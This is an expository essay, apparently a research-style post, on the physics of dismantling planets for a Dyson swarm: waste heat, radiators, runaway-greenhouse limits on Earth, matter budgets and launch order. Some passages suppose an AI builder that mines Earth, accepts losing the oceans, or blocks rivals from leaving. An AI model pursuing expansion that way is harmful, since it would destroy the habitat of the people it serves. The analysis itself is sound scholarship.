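Bradbury (1999) replied two days later in *Planetary Dismantlement*, proposing to send the power as laser light of a single colour, matched to receivers that would turn 70 to 90 percent of it into electricity. That is much more efficient than ordinary solar cells, which have to convert the Sun's whole spectrum, but still far too inefficient for his schedule. Lifting Mercury in 11 days takes 1.9 × 10²⁴ watts, and Mercury's surface at 2,000 K can radiate only 6.8 × 10¹⁹ watts, so the receivers and launchers together would have to be 99.996 percent efficient.

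Leitl accused Bradbury of glossing over waste heat, and Bradbury agreed that he had. His gut feeling was that the heat should go first into the planet, then into the departing cargo, and finally into radiators on tall stalks, with coolant pumped up the stalks. If all that failed, he would vaporise the planet and let the gas condense on thin surfaces in space. He calculated that a sphere of condensers 100,000 km in radius would have to catch about a kilogram per square metre every second.

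Condensing iron vapour releases about 6 MJ/kg, so condensers at that distance would have to run at about 3,000 K, close to iron's boiling point. For a sphere of cooler, diamond-like radiators, Bradbury gave a radius of 20 million km, about a third of the distance from Mercury to the Sun. Vaporising the planet moves the heat into space, where there is more room for radiators, but it still has to be radiated away.

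Leitl thought asteroids were fundamentally easier to dismantle because they have more surface for their volume. Bradbury agreed but wanted to begin at Mercury, where stronger sunlight would speed up the early growth. He suggested mining Mercury until it melted, then using the power to dismantle the asteroids.

### Mirrors, beams and the second law

A later argument on an online forum began when a commenter called weverka said that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan broke the second law of thermodynamics, because it would concentrate sunlight on Mercury more strongly than any mirrors could.

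The rule about mirrors is correct. No arrangement of mirrors or lenses can give a target more power per square metre than the Sun's own surface emits. The best they can do is make the Sun fill the sky in every direction. Mercury would then receive

3.83 × 10²⁶ W × (2,440 km ÷ 695,700 km)² = 4.7 × 10²¹ W

weverka got about 10¹⁵ watts, having taken the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's. It is 285 times Mercury's. Against the 10²⁴ watts that weverka read off the model's graph, the mistake made the plan look a billion times too powerful. The real excess is about 200.

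A factor of 200 would still rule out lighting Mercury directly with mirrors, but in Armstrong and Sandberg's preprint the mirrors focus light on engines or solar cells in space, which then beam power to the planet. One of the two researchers replied in the thread that mirrors do have this limit and that converting the light first avoids it, with some losses.

weverka answered that the second law forbids the concentration by any method. If sunlight could make Mercury hotter than the Sun, an engine running between the two would produce free energy. This overlooks the heat that the collectors throw away. A collector near Mercury that turns a third of its sunlight into electricity settles at about 480 K and radiates the other two thirds into space. Entropy, the quantity that the second law says can't fall overall, is proportional to energy divided by temperature. Two thirds of a joule leaving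 at 480 K carries about eight times as much entropy as one joule of sunlight brought in at 5,772 K, so the law is satisfied with plenty to spare. Any engine run between Mercury and the Sun could at best return the work already spent.

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the maximum efficiency of a collector as the Carnot limit, 1 − T(cold)/T(hot). For a collector at 480 K, that is about 92 percent, well above the one-third assumed in the Mercury model. A more familiar example is an arc welder running on solar panels, which can produce a plasma hotter than the Sun's surface.

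weverka's other objection, that the equipment on Mercury would melt, is much better. It came with another inflated number, though, since weverka thought the builder would need radiators more than a billion times the area of Mercury. Radiating 10²⁴ watts at 2,000 K takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ square metres, or 15,000 times Mercury's surface. The reply from the paper's side conceded that removing heat was not trivial and might slow down any mining concentrated in one place. It gave this as a reason to work at many sites in the asteroid belt.

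### Hot cargo and hot planets

Bradbury's first two places to put the heat, the planet and the cargo, can hold less than they seem to, because the planet's rock later becomes the cargo. Counting them separately counts the same heat capacity twice. Their combined capacity depends on how much heat each kilogram of rock can carry away when it is launched.

Rock or iron leaving at 2,000 K carries roughly 2 MJ/kg, made up of about 1.6 MJ to heat it and 0.4 MJ to melt it. Bradbury imagined pouring the liquid into crucibles of sapphire or tungsten carbide, or freezing just the outside of each load for long enough to launch it. If the cargo is to remove all the waste heat, the efficiency must be at least

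η = e/(e + 2)

where e is the average lifting energy in MJ/kg. For Mercury, with e = 5.42, this is 73 percent. The Moon needs only 46 percent, while Earth, at 41.7 MJ/kg, needs 95 percent.

So a good launcher could in principle dismantle Mercury without radiating any heat from its surface, and the limit in the table would no longer apply. The launcher would have to keep its coils cool while handling molten rock. Refining would also have to wait, because the 81 MJ/kg that the Mercury model allows for other work is far more than the 2 MJ/kg of heat that the cargo can carry away.

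Earth's hot interior makes the method harder to use. Mantle rock would cool as the pressure on it dropped, but it would still reach the surface at about 1,600 K, already holding about 1.4 MJ/kg of heat. It could then absorb only about 0.6 MJ/kg of waste heat, which raises the required efficiency to nearly 99 percent. Earth's interior holds roughly 10³¹ joules of heat in total, about 4 percent of the planet's binding energy. Mercury's interior is hot too, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a builder might use its heat for power.

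Storing heat deep in a planet is also slow. At the rate thequantummilkman gives for heat spreading through silicate rock, it would travel about 25 metres in a decade. A builder would have to pump the heat down or wait until the planet was molten and could mix by convection. The Sun's full output would melt all of Mercury in about 20 minutes, not the few hours that the post gives.

### Bigger radiators

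Radiators raised above the ground look more promising. Dismantling Mercury evenly over 31 years at 50 percent efficiency would produce 1.8 × 10²¹ watts of waste heat. Radiating that heat at 1,000 K would require 430 times Mercury's surface area. The array's outer boundary must have that area, because radiators packed more tightly would absorb one another's heat. A sphere that size would have a radius of about 50,000 km, well inside the region where Mercury's gravity dominates.

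At 1 kg per square metre, the radiators would need only a ten-millionth of Mercury's mass. Moving the heat to them would be harder. If each kilogram of coolant carried 1 MJ, more than five kilograms would have to travel up to the radiators and back for every kilogram of rock launched. thequantummilkman suggests holding the radiators up with orbital rings, bands of material that circle the planet fast enough to support platforms above them, but does not estimate the energy needed to keep the rings stable.

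Refrigerators could help up to the temperature at which their hot side melts, although the post gives that limit as a reason for pessimism about them. An ideal heat pump that takes heat from machinery at 1,000 K and releases it at 2,000 K uses one joule of work for each joule it removes, so the radiator must shed twice as much heat. But each square metre of radiator emits 16 times as much at 2,000 K as at 1,000 K, so the same radiator can cool eight times as much machinery.

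thequantummilkman also considers more violent methods. One is to blast rock off the planet with antimatter, leaving no machinery behind to melt, and return once the surface has cooled. Another is to drop Ceres onto Mercury. Using the arrival energy of belt material and Mercury's escape energy, the impact would release about 128 MJ for each kilogram of Ceres, or 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules. That is under 7 percent of Mercury's binding energy, and much of it would become heat in the planet.

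### How much heat Earth's surface can take

On Earth, heat becomes a problem long before machines melt. Almost all of the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses ends up as heat. This heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the planet's surface, compared with about 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how far this heat would warm an Earth-like planet if energy use kept growing. Their formula is

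ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q/((1 − a)S)]^(1/4) − 1

T₀ is the present surface temperature, 288 K, and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight at Earth's distance and a is the share of it that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The two chosen danger points are a rapid warming of 6 K, which might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, and a temperature of around 330 K, 42 K warmer than now, at which a planet could start losing its water to space.

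The formula gives 20 W/m² for the first and 172 W/m² for the second. Both figures are too high, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 W/m² and is expected to warm Earth by about 3 K. At that rate, 1.3 W/m² of waste heat would warm Earth by 1 K, and 8 W/m² would warm it by 6 K.

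Waste heat above a certain rate would evaporate the oceans. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that a very wet atmosphere radiates to space mainly from its upper layers. Warming the surface adds more vapour underneath but doesn't change the temperature of those layers, so the planet can't radiate any more than before. If heat keeps coming in faster than this limit, the surface warms until it reaches about 1,400 K and radiates at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. By then the whole ocean has evaporated.

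Earth now radiates about 239 W/m². Goldblatt and Watson quote calculated runaway greenhouse limits of 290 and 310 W/m², and *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites later values of 276 and 293. A three-dimensional climate model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) used a limit of 282 W/m², which is 43 W/m² more than Earth radiates now. In that model, the runaway began when average sunlight rose from 341 to just over 375 W/m², which implies that the planet reflected less sunlight as it warmed. If waste heat had the same effect, only about 26 W/m² of it could be added before Earth reached the limit.

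These studies mostly consider a brighter Sun, but the source of the heat makes little difference. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated from within by tides, treats heat released inside a planet as equivalent to absorbed starlight. Carbon dioxide instead makes it harder for heat to leave, and Goldblatt and Watson think it is unlikely to cause a full runaway. They also warn that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

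| Effect on Earth | Extra heat | Total power | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 K of warming | 1.3 W/m² | 7 × 10¹⁴ W | 5 |
| 6 K, with feedbacks | 8 W/m² | 4 × 10¹⁵ W | 8 |
| 6 K, by Balbi and Lingam's formula | 20 W/m² | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 9 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 26 to 43 W/m² | 1.3 to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 9 to 10 |

Ten doublings take 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, and about 50 years at the 15 percent that Nachtrieb and Smith consider possible with AI. Their thermal limit comes later, at 67 years, because they set it at the boiling point of water and ignore the effect of vapour. At one doubling a month, which might be possible with Binder's energy system, ten doublings take less than a year.

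Balbi and Lingam also give a ceiling on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. Their value of 0.85 to 0.9 is 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, or at most 2 W/m². That is far too low for the calculation they describe, in which a planet warms from the cold edge of its star's habitable zone to the hot edge. For a star like the Sun, the sunlight at those edges differs by roughly 1,000 W/m². They seem to have entered the difference as a multiple of Earth's sunlight instead of in W/m².

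Evaporating the oceans takes about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules, so if the industry exceeded the runaway limit by 10 W/m², they would take some 20,000 years to evaporate. But after ten more doublings, the industry would supply that much heat in about five years.

### Solar power and sunshades

Solar panels on the ground heat the planet less than fusion plants or power beamed from space, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed Earth anyway. They add heat mainly by being darker than the land they cover. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder estimates that panels on all of Earth's land would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, converting roughly a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them. If land reflects a quarter of that sunlight and panels reflect a twentieth, the darkening adds about as much heat as the panels deliver in power. Spread over the globe, this added heat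 is 12 W/m², enough to warm Earth by more than 6 K. Paler panels, or panels over ground already dark, would add less.

A builder could release more waste heat without further warming Earth by shading the planet. Blocking a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs would offset 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. Blocking all of it would offset 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, between two and three doublings beyond the runaway limit, but would leave the surface dark. Goldblatt and Watson discuss sunshades as a defence against a brightening Sun and worry that they would need too much maintenance.

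### Exporting rock from a habitable Earth

Suppose that an industry launches rock from Earth at 50 percent efficiency and keeps the warming from its waste heat to about 1 K. It can then produce 7 × 10¹⁴ watts of heat and put the same amount of power into lifting. At 62.6 MJ/kg, the yearly export is

7 × 10¹⁴ W × 3.16 × 10⁷ s ÷ 62.6 × 10⁶ J/kg = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ kg

or about 350 billion tonnes. That is several times what all the world's mines, quarries, farms and forests now produce. It is still very slow for a project in space: launching the lightest swarm would take more than 500,000 years, and removing the crust would take about 70 million. Launchers that were 90 percent efficient could export nine times as much for the same warming. This budget also assumes that no other industry on Earth adds any heat.

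Allowing 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat would bring Earth to the edge of a runaway greenhouse effect and cut the time needed to launch the swarm's mass to about 18,000 years. A builder willing to lose the oceans could let the surface reach 1,000 K and launch the same mass in about 14 years, almost as quickly as from Mercury.

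## How much matter a solar-system project needs

A builder in space would need Earth's matter only if the project were too big for the sources that are easier to lift from. For a Dyson swarm, the mass depends on the areal density of the collectors and their distance r from the Sun:

swarm mass = areal density × 4πr²

The area to cover is 4.21 × 10²² m² at Mercury's distance and 2.81 × 10²³ m² at Earth's. Covering it with the same collectors therefore takes 6.7 times as much matter at Earth's distance, though the collectors run cooler there.

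### The lightest possible collector

Sunlight pushes on anything that absorbs it. The push on each square metre is L/(4πr²c), where L is the solar output and c the speed of light. The Sun's gravity pulls the same square metre inwards with a force of GMm/r², where M is the Sun's mass and m the mass of that square metre. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so they balance at the same areal density everywhere:

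m = L/(4πGMc) = 0.77 g for each square metre

*Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) rounds this minimum to 0.8 g/m² and compares it to the thinnest gold leaf. Sunlight would blow a lighter collector away unless the collector could redirect the light's momentum. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) considers perfect mirrors, which need at least about 1.5 g/m² because reflecting light pushes them twice as hard as absorbing it would.

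Wright cites opaque metal films of about 0.1 g/m², so a film this thin can be made, but keeping it in place is harder. At the minimum density, the Sun's gravity and the pressure of sunlight cancel, so the collectors hover instead of orbiting. McInnes finds that a hovering swarm is unstable unless its mirrors form a dense cloud around the star. *Ground to Dust* calculates that the Sun's slow brightening would clear such a swarm out of the solar system within about 100,000 years if nothing corrected its position.

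The mass of a bare film also excludes wires, engines and radiators. The iron film that Armstrong and Sandberg expected to use is about a thousandth of a millimetre thick and weighs 7.9 g/m² even without its struts, which is ten times the minimum.

### What each source could supply

Menichella (2026), in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*, puts the mass of the main asteroid belt at 2.39 × 10²¹ kg, give or take 20 percent. Astronomers estimate the belt's mass from its gravitational pull on planets and spacecraft. *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (2018) added the masses of the 301 largest asteroids to the mass of a ring representing all the others, and found that small bodies and dust make up about 4.5 percent of the total. Ceres makes up 39 percent of the belt's mass.

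The table compares six complete swarms with four possible sources. The last four columns give the swarm's mass as a multiple of each source.

| Collector and distance | Swarm mass (kg) | Asteroid belt | Moon | Mercury | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kg/m², Mercury's distance | 1.7 × 10²³ | 69 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| 3.92 kg/m², Earth's distance | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 460 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| 1 kg/m², Mercury's distance | 4.2 × 10²² | 18 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
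| 1 kg/m², Earth's distance | 2.8 × 10²³ | 120 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.047 |
| 0.77 g/m², Mercury's distance | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.014 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
| 0.77 g/m², Earth's distance | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |

The asteroid belt could supply the lightest swarm at either Mercury's or Earth's distance from the Sun, but collectors of 1 kg/m² would need 18 belts even at Mercury's distance. Spread over the whole sphere, the belt's mass comes to 57 g/m² at Mercury's distance, between the weights of kitchen foil and office paper per square metre, and 8.5 g/m² at Earth's. At the belt's own distance, 2.7 times Earth's, it comes to only 1.2 g/m², which is enough for the lightest black film but too little for mirrors.

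Mercury could supply a swarm at its own distance from the Sun with collectors of either 1 kg/m² or 3.92 kg/m². At Earth's distance, it has enough matter only for the lighter collectors. None of the six swarms would use more than a fifth of Earth's mass.

These figures assume that every kilogram is usable. If only half of the rock is suitable, as in the Mercury model, the required masses double, and a swarm of 1 kg/m² at Earth's distance from the Sun would need 1.7 times the mass of Mercury.

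They also assume that no collector shades another. For collectors in random orbits, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* gives the share of sunlight caught as 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is the total collector area divided by 4πr². An area of 4πr² would catch 63 percent. Catching 90 percent would take 2.3 times that area, and 99 percent 4.6 times. Catching the last few percent therefore takes the most matter, and a builder short of material could forgo it.

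### Computers and their radiators

Bradbury wanted the matter for a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers around the Sun in which each shell runs on the heat from the one inside it. He estimated that Mercury or the Moon had enough mass for all the processors needed to use the whole solar output, although he hadn't settled whether either contained the right elements. He wrote that the "killer" was the mass of the radiators. Packing the processors more tightly required even heavier radiators, because pumping coolant through them took more power.

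Colder computers can do more with the same energy. An ordinary computer must spend at least kT ln 2 of energy to erase one bit of information, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the number of operations per joule. But each square metre of radiator then sheds only a sixteenth as much heat. Wright concludes that doubling the computing rate takes 16 times as much material.

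Radiating the Sun's entire output L at temperature T takes an area of L/(σT⁴), where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. A complete sphere at Earth's distance, radiating from its outer face, would settle at 394 K. Cooling the computers to 197 K would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ m² of radiator. At the 1 kg/m² that Bradbury assumed, the radiator would have three quarters of Earth's mass.

A computing project could therefore use up Earth, but with steeply diminishing returns. All of Mercury's mass in such radiators would hold the temperature at about 378 K. The four rocky planets together have 36 times as much mass and would lower the temperature to about 155 K, which raises the computing rate only 2.4 times. Doubling the radiator mass raises the rate by 19 percent. Radiators half as thick would need half the mass. Wright notes that nobody knows whether reversible computers, which avoid erasing information,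 could escape the limit.

Memory needs much less matter. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a diamond that stores data in the pattern of two kinds of carbon atom, at 5 × 10²² bits per gram. A billion tonnes of it, about the mass of a small mountain, would hold 5 × 10³⁷ bits.

### Shielding and solid structures

*Ground to Dust* considers a much heavier swarm of solid collectors or habitats, at 1,000 kg/m², the same as a layer of water one metre deep. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the swarm would have 47 times Earth's mass, or about 24 times the mass of all four rocky planets combined. Even this layer would be thin protection against cosmic rays, because it has only a tenth as much mass per square metre as Earth's atmosphere.

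Shielding the whole sphere to this depth would require mining the giant planets, since Earth could supply only about 2 percent of the mass needed. Shielding a hundredth of it would take about half of Earth's mass.

### Collisions and worn parts

A swarm also needs matter for repairs. *Ground to Dust* calculates how long a complete swarm would last if its collectors lost their guidance and their orbits became random. At Earth's distance, a collector's first collision would be expected within about two months. Each collision would throw out fragments fast enough to destroy more collectors, and the swarm would destroy itself within about a year.

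Orderly orbits delay this. According to the paper, the most durable arrangement is a set of circular belts of collectors, one outside another, each tilted slightly more than the last. Planets, sunlight and passing stars still disturb the belts, so the collectors have to keep correcting their paths. They could probably do this by reflecting sunlight instead of using propellant.

Heavier collectors are better protected from the uneven push of sunlight, but a massive swarm disturbs its own orbits through gravity. At Earth's distance from the Sun, this disturbance takes roughly 330,000 years divided by the swarm's mass in Earth masses. That is about seven million years for a swarm of 1 kg/m², but only about 7,000 years for the swarm of 1,000 kg/m². Active steering could counter this too, but the disturbance is still a reason not to add mass needlessly.

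Maintenance robots could turn wreckage and worn parts into new collectors, but sunlight would still blow the finest dust out of the solar system. *Ground to Dust* suggests mining solid bodies to replace this lost material, and *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* predicts that large swarms would process and wear down planetary masses of material over time.

Nobody knows how large the losses would be. Suppose collectors of 1 kg/m² at Mercury's distance last ten years and recycling each one loses 0.01 percent of its mass. The swarm then loses 4.2 × 10¹⁷ kg a year. The asteroid belt could replace those losses for about 5,700 years, and what remained of Mercury could do so for about 680,000. If recycling lost 1 percent instead, those times would fall to 57 years and 6,800 years. Poor recycling could create a demand for Earth's matter long after the swarm was complete.

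### Earth's share of the available matter

Earth's share of the available matter ranges from half to almost nothing, depending on what the total includes.

| Total | Mass in Earths | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rocky planets, the Moon and the asteroid belt | 1.99 | 50 percent |
| All eight planets | 447 | 0.22 percent |
| The whole solar system, including the Sun | 333,500 | 3 millionths |

The masses are Menichella's, except that the total for the four rocky planets is corrected from 2.07 to 1.98 Earth masses, the sum of the masses Menichella lists for them.

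For a project that needs energy, the most relevant figure is Earth's share of the solar system's mass, three millionths, because nearly all the fuel is in the Sun. Even that figure overstates Earth's importance, since Earth contains very little of the hydrogen and helium that stars burn. Its rock would be useful only for building collectors, and Mercury has enough material for those unless they are heavy or far from the Sun.

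The 0.22 percent share is the relevant figure for a builder who can use hydrogen and helium in bulk, perhaps as stored fuel. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* estimates that the giant planets contain 3.8 × 10²⁶ kg of usable fusion fuel. Fusing all of it would release 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules, about as much energy as the Sun emits in four million years.

Earth has 50 percent of the rock and metal in the inner solar system, and Venus has another 41 percent. Mercury, Mars, the Moon and the asteroid belt together have only about 9 percent, or 1.05 × 10²⁴ kg. A project that needs more than that has to take some from Venus or Earth, or go further out.

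There is more solid matter beyond the asteroid belt. Jupiter's four largest moons have a total mass of 3.9 × 10²³ kg, more than Mercury's, but sunlight there is only 1/27 as strong as at Earth. The Oort cloud, a shell of comets, might contain ten Earth masses of ice and rock. Menichella gives a range of roughly 2 to 100 Earth masses. These comets are thousands of times further from the Sun than Earth is.

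### Lifting matter from the Sun

The Sun is by far the largest source, with 99.86 percent of the solar system's mass. About 1.3 percent of the Sun is elements heavier than helium, or some 4,500 Earth masses. One way to extract this material is to focus sunlight from a swarm onto a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas there moves fast enough to escape.

The Sun's escape energy, GM/R, is about 191,000 MJ/kg, or 3,000 times Earth's. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* lists it as 20,000 MJ/kg, almost ten times too low. The paper proposes lifting 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year from the Sun with about 1 percent of the solar output. With the correct escape energy, that rate requires at least 0.08 percent of the output, so the plan is still possible if the lifting is about 8 percent efficient.

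The mirrors themselves would need little matter because the plan puts them only ten solar radii from the Sun's centre. According to the paper, a complete swarm of half-millimetre foil at that distance would use 0.7 percent of Mercury's mass. Catching 1 percent of the light would take a hundredth as much.

At the proposed rate, the builder would collect an Earth's mass of gas in about 120,000 years. Most of it would be hydrogen and helium, so collecting an Earth's mass of heavier elements would take about nine million years. Even with the Sun's whole output and perfect efficiency, extracting an Earth's mass of rock-forming material from the Sun would take about 7,000 years, compared with 7.5 days for taking Earth apart.

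## Which body would be mined first

All the factories that could build machinery for dismantling planets are on Earth. A builder there can expand at home, send machinery elsewhere, or do both. If it wants to grow as fast as possible, the order in which it mines the planets, moons and asteroids depends on how quickly industry can grow at each site, which is only partly determined by the energy needed to lift material away.

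### Why growth would start on Earth

Material mined and used on Earth doesn't have to be lifted out of a planet's gravity, and Earth already has mines, power stations and suppliers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and found that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so ore could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time towards two years.

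None of those 402 industries exists on the Moon or Mercury. A seed would need a substitute for each one it relied on, though it wouldn't have to copy them all.

Earth also has better ore. Hot water moving through the crust has concentrated copper and many other metals into deposits, while the Moon is dry and has few such deposits. But the supply of good ore is limited. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* lists the materials needed to cover all of Earth's land with solar power systems. The 164 billion tonnes of iron are within known resources, but the 5.3 billion tonnes of copper are about 3.5 times known resources. Ordinary crustal rock contains more than 100,000 times that much copper, at a few dozen parts per million, so a builder could get more by using more energy.

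Distance matters more the faster an industry grows. An industry that doubles every month grows elevenfold in the 105 days that a part takes to travel from Earth to Mercury, and about 30,000-fold in the 15 months it takes to reach the asteroid belt. Any part that a distant site couldn't make itself would soon hold back its growth. The Moon is a few days away, and in three days the same industry grows by 7 percent.

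People who expect an AI to mine Earth first often point out that mining companies dig strip mines in Australia instead of mining the asteroids. An AI would find spaceflight easier than people do, but it would find strip mining easier too, so its ability alone gives it no reason to prefer space. The asteroid belt also holds less of most materials than Earth's crust, since it has about a tenth of the mass. It does have far more platinum than the crust, because most of Earth's platinum sank into the core.

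The comparison is good evidence about where mining would begin but weaker evidence about where it would continue, because Australian mines serve customers on Earth. Asteroid metal has to travel a long way to reach those customers, but a factory in the belt could use it locally.

Data centres are a closer test, since they can do their work in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth. In May 2026 it put launch costs at about $1,500 per kilogram, and calculated that they would have to fall to around $100 per kilogram for orbital data centres to match the cost of those on Earth. If 9 percent of the chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, a station loses 38 percent of its computing power in five years. Without a transformative advance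 in AI, Forethought expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks much of what companies build in the following decade could be. The satellites would come from factories on Earth, so moving computers into space would at first increase mining on the ground.

*Prediction*, an essay about an AI that wants to make as many squiggles as possible, adds that transforming Earth takes far less technology than going beyond it. No factory can yet supply itself in space.

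### Why a builder would leave early

If energy use doubled about ten more times, waste heat would push Earth into a runaway greenhouse. In its 2025 study of industrial growth, Forethought estimated how many robots Earth could support and expected energy, not raw material, to set the limit. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, at 100 watts each, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. At 70 kg each, they would weigh 7 × 10¹⁵ kg in total, as much as a layer of rock five millimetres thick over the whole globe. Growth on Earth would therefore reach its energy and heat limits while almost all of the planet's matter was still unused.

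Tolley (2017), in *Robotic Asteroid Mining*, similarly argued that a human economy confined to Earth would probably reach environmental and economic limits long before it was big enough to pay for starships, and that expanding into the solar system could avoid those limits.

Other sites also have advantages that Earth lacks, such as the strong sunlight near Mercury and the absence of air to slow a mass driver's payloads. Earth's deep gravity well is a good reason to stop exporting material in bulk, but it hardly matters when exporting a seed. Even at Starship's 550 MJ/kg, putting a billion tonnes into low orbit in a year would take about 17 terawatts, slightly less than humanity uses now. After Earth's industry had doubled five times, that would be under 3 percent of the power available to it.

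The builder doesn't have to choose one place. Some writers argue that an AI could mine Earth and expand into space at the same time, and the arithmetic supports them. If an industry doubles every year and sends away a thousandth of its machinery, the loss sets it back by

1 year × log₂(1/0.999) = about half a day

Leaving early therefore gives the builder no reason to stop mining Earth.

### The Moon, the asteroids or Mercury

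The first self-copying machine, or seed, could be small. Armstrong and Sandberg took 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit, based on a probe that Freitas designed in 1980. That probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel slowly. For their own probes, Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a machine of only 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can build a large solar-powered structure. But an acorn has soil, air and water to work with, so 500 tonnes is the safer figure for planning.

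The table shows what it would take to land a 500-tonne seed by rocket, starting from low Earth orbit. It uses the rocket equation with an exhaust speed of 4.5 km/s and leaves out the mass of engines and tanks. Each Starship load is 100 tonnes.

| Destination | Change in speed | Mass in low orbit | Starship loads | Flight time | Sunlight compared with Earth's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 5.7 km/s | 1,800 t | 18 | 3 to 5 days | 1 |
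| Small belt asteroid | 9.6 km/s | 4,300 t | 43 | 15 months | 0.14 |
| Mercury | 16.1 km/s | 18,000 t | 177 | 105 days | 6.7 |

The Moon is the easiest place to learn to mine. Radio signals take 1.3 seconds to get there, so operators on Earth could steer machines almost directly. Replacement parts could arrive within a week. The drawback is that each night lasts two weeks.

Asteroids are easy to launch from, but collectors in the belt take a long time to generate as much energy as was spent on them. Belt asteroids more than a kilometre across are also typically around a million kilometres apart, so an industry that exhausted one would have to travel far to the next. Ceres is big enough to supply it for a long time. Some asteroids pass close to Earth and are easier to reach than the Moon's surface, but together they have far too little mass for even the lightest swarm.

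Mercury is the hardest of the three to reach and has the most solar power available. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that a major government could already set up a small mining operation there, though at great expense. They also expected more waste at first, because the surface contains less iron than the core.

A builder in a hurry might first test its machines on the Moon, then put most of its effort into Mercury. If the machines worked without help from the start, the builder could go straight to Mercury.

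### A larger seed or an earlier start

An industry that starts with mass m and doubles every T years reaches mass M after

time = T × log₂(M/m)

Making the seed N times larger saves a time of T × log₂N, where T is the industry's doubling time. A thousandfold increase therefore saves about ten doublings, which is about ten years if the industry doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month.

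For example, a 500-tonne seed needs 48.5 doublings to reach 2 × 10²⁰ kg, the mass of the lightest swarm. That takes 48.5 years at one doubling a year, or four years at one a month. A 500,000-tonne seed would take 38.5 years or 3.2 years at the same rates.

The larger seed takes longer to prepare. If the builder always puts the same share of Earth's industry into the seed, it has to wait for that industry to grow a thousandfold, which also takes ten doublings, but at Earth's growth rate.

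| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time at the new site | Extra wait | Time saved | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 year | 10 months | 10 years | about 9 years sooner |
| 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 10 years | no difference |
| 1 month | 1 month | 10 months | 10 months | no difference |
| 1 year | 1 month | 10 years | 10 months | about 9 years later |

So waiting leads to an earlier finish as long as industry grows faster on Earth than it would at the new site. That is likely at first, because a new site would have crude machines and no suppliers. Once growth on Earth slows, further waiting delays the finish.

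The share could change, though. The world makes 500,000 tonnes of steel in a little over two hours, but launching that much finished machinery is much harder. Landing 500,000 tonnes on the Moon means putting about 1.8 million tonnes into low Earth orbit, including propellant. That would take some 600 years at today's rate of roughly 3,000 tonnes a year, or under two years at Musk's target of a million tons a year.

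Whether a larger seed is worth waiting for depends on how quickly the machines copy themselves. If their number doubles every year, the larger seed saves ten years, so it is worth spending several years on more rockets. If it doubles every month, the larger seed saves only ten months, which is less than the time needed to launch it even at Musk's target, so the builder should send a small seed as soon as it works.

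Launch capacity could also grow much faster than the economy, since it starts from so little. Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double. If the builder stays for five doublings and ends up launching a billion tonnes a year, about 285 million tonnes would land on the Moon each year. A seed that size saves 19 doublings compared with one of 500 tonnes. Reaching that launch capacity within five years would require doubling it about every three months, which may be unrealistic. But with a thousandth of that capacity, the larger seed would still save nine doublings, more than the five spent waiting.

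Competition could bring the departure forward. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the output. A rival with a quarter of the leader's industry could still match the leader in space by sending its seed two doublings earlier. The leader would then have to leave sooner or stop the rival from leaving.

### The likely order

If machines can copy themselves without people, nobody stops them, and industry in space eventually doubles about as fast as industry on Earth, the builder would start by using Earth's surface heavily. Within the first few doublings, it would send seed machines to the Moon or nearby asteroids, and then to Mercury.

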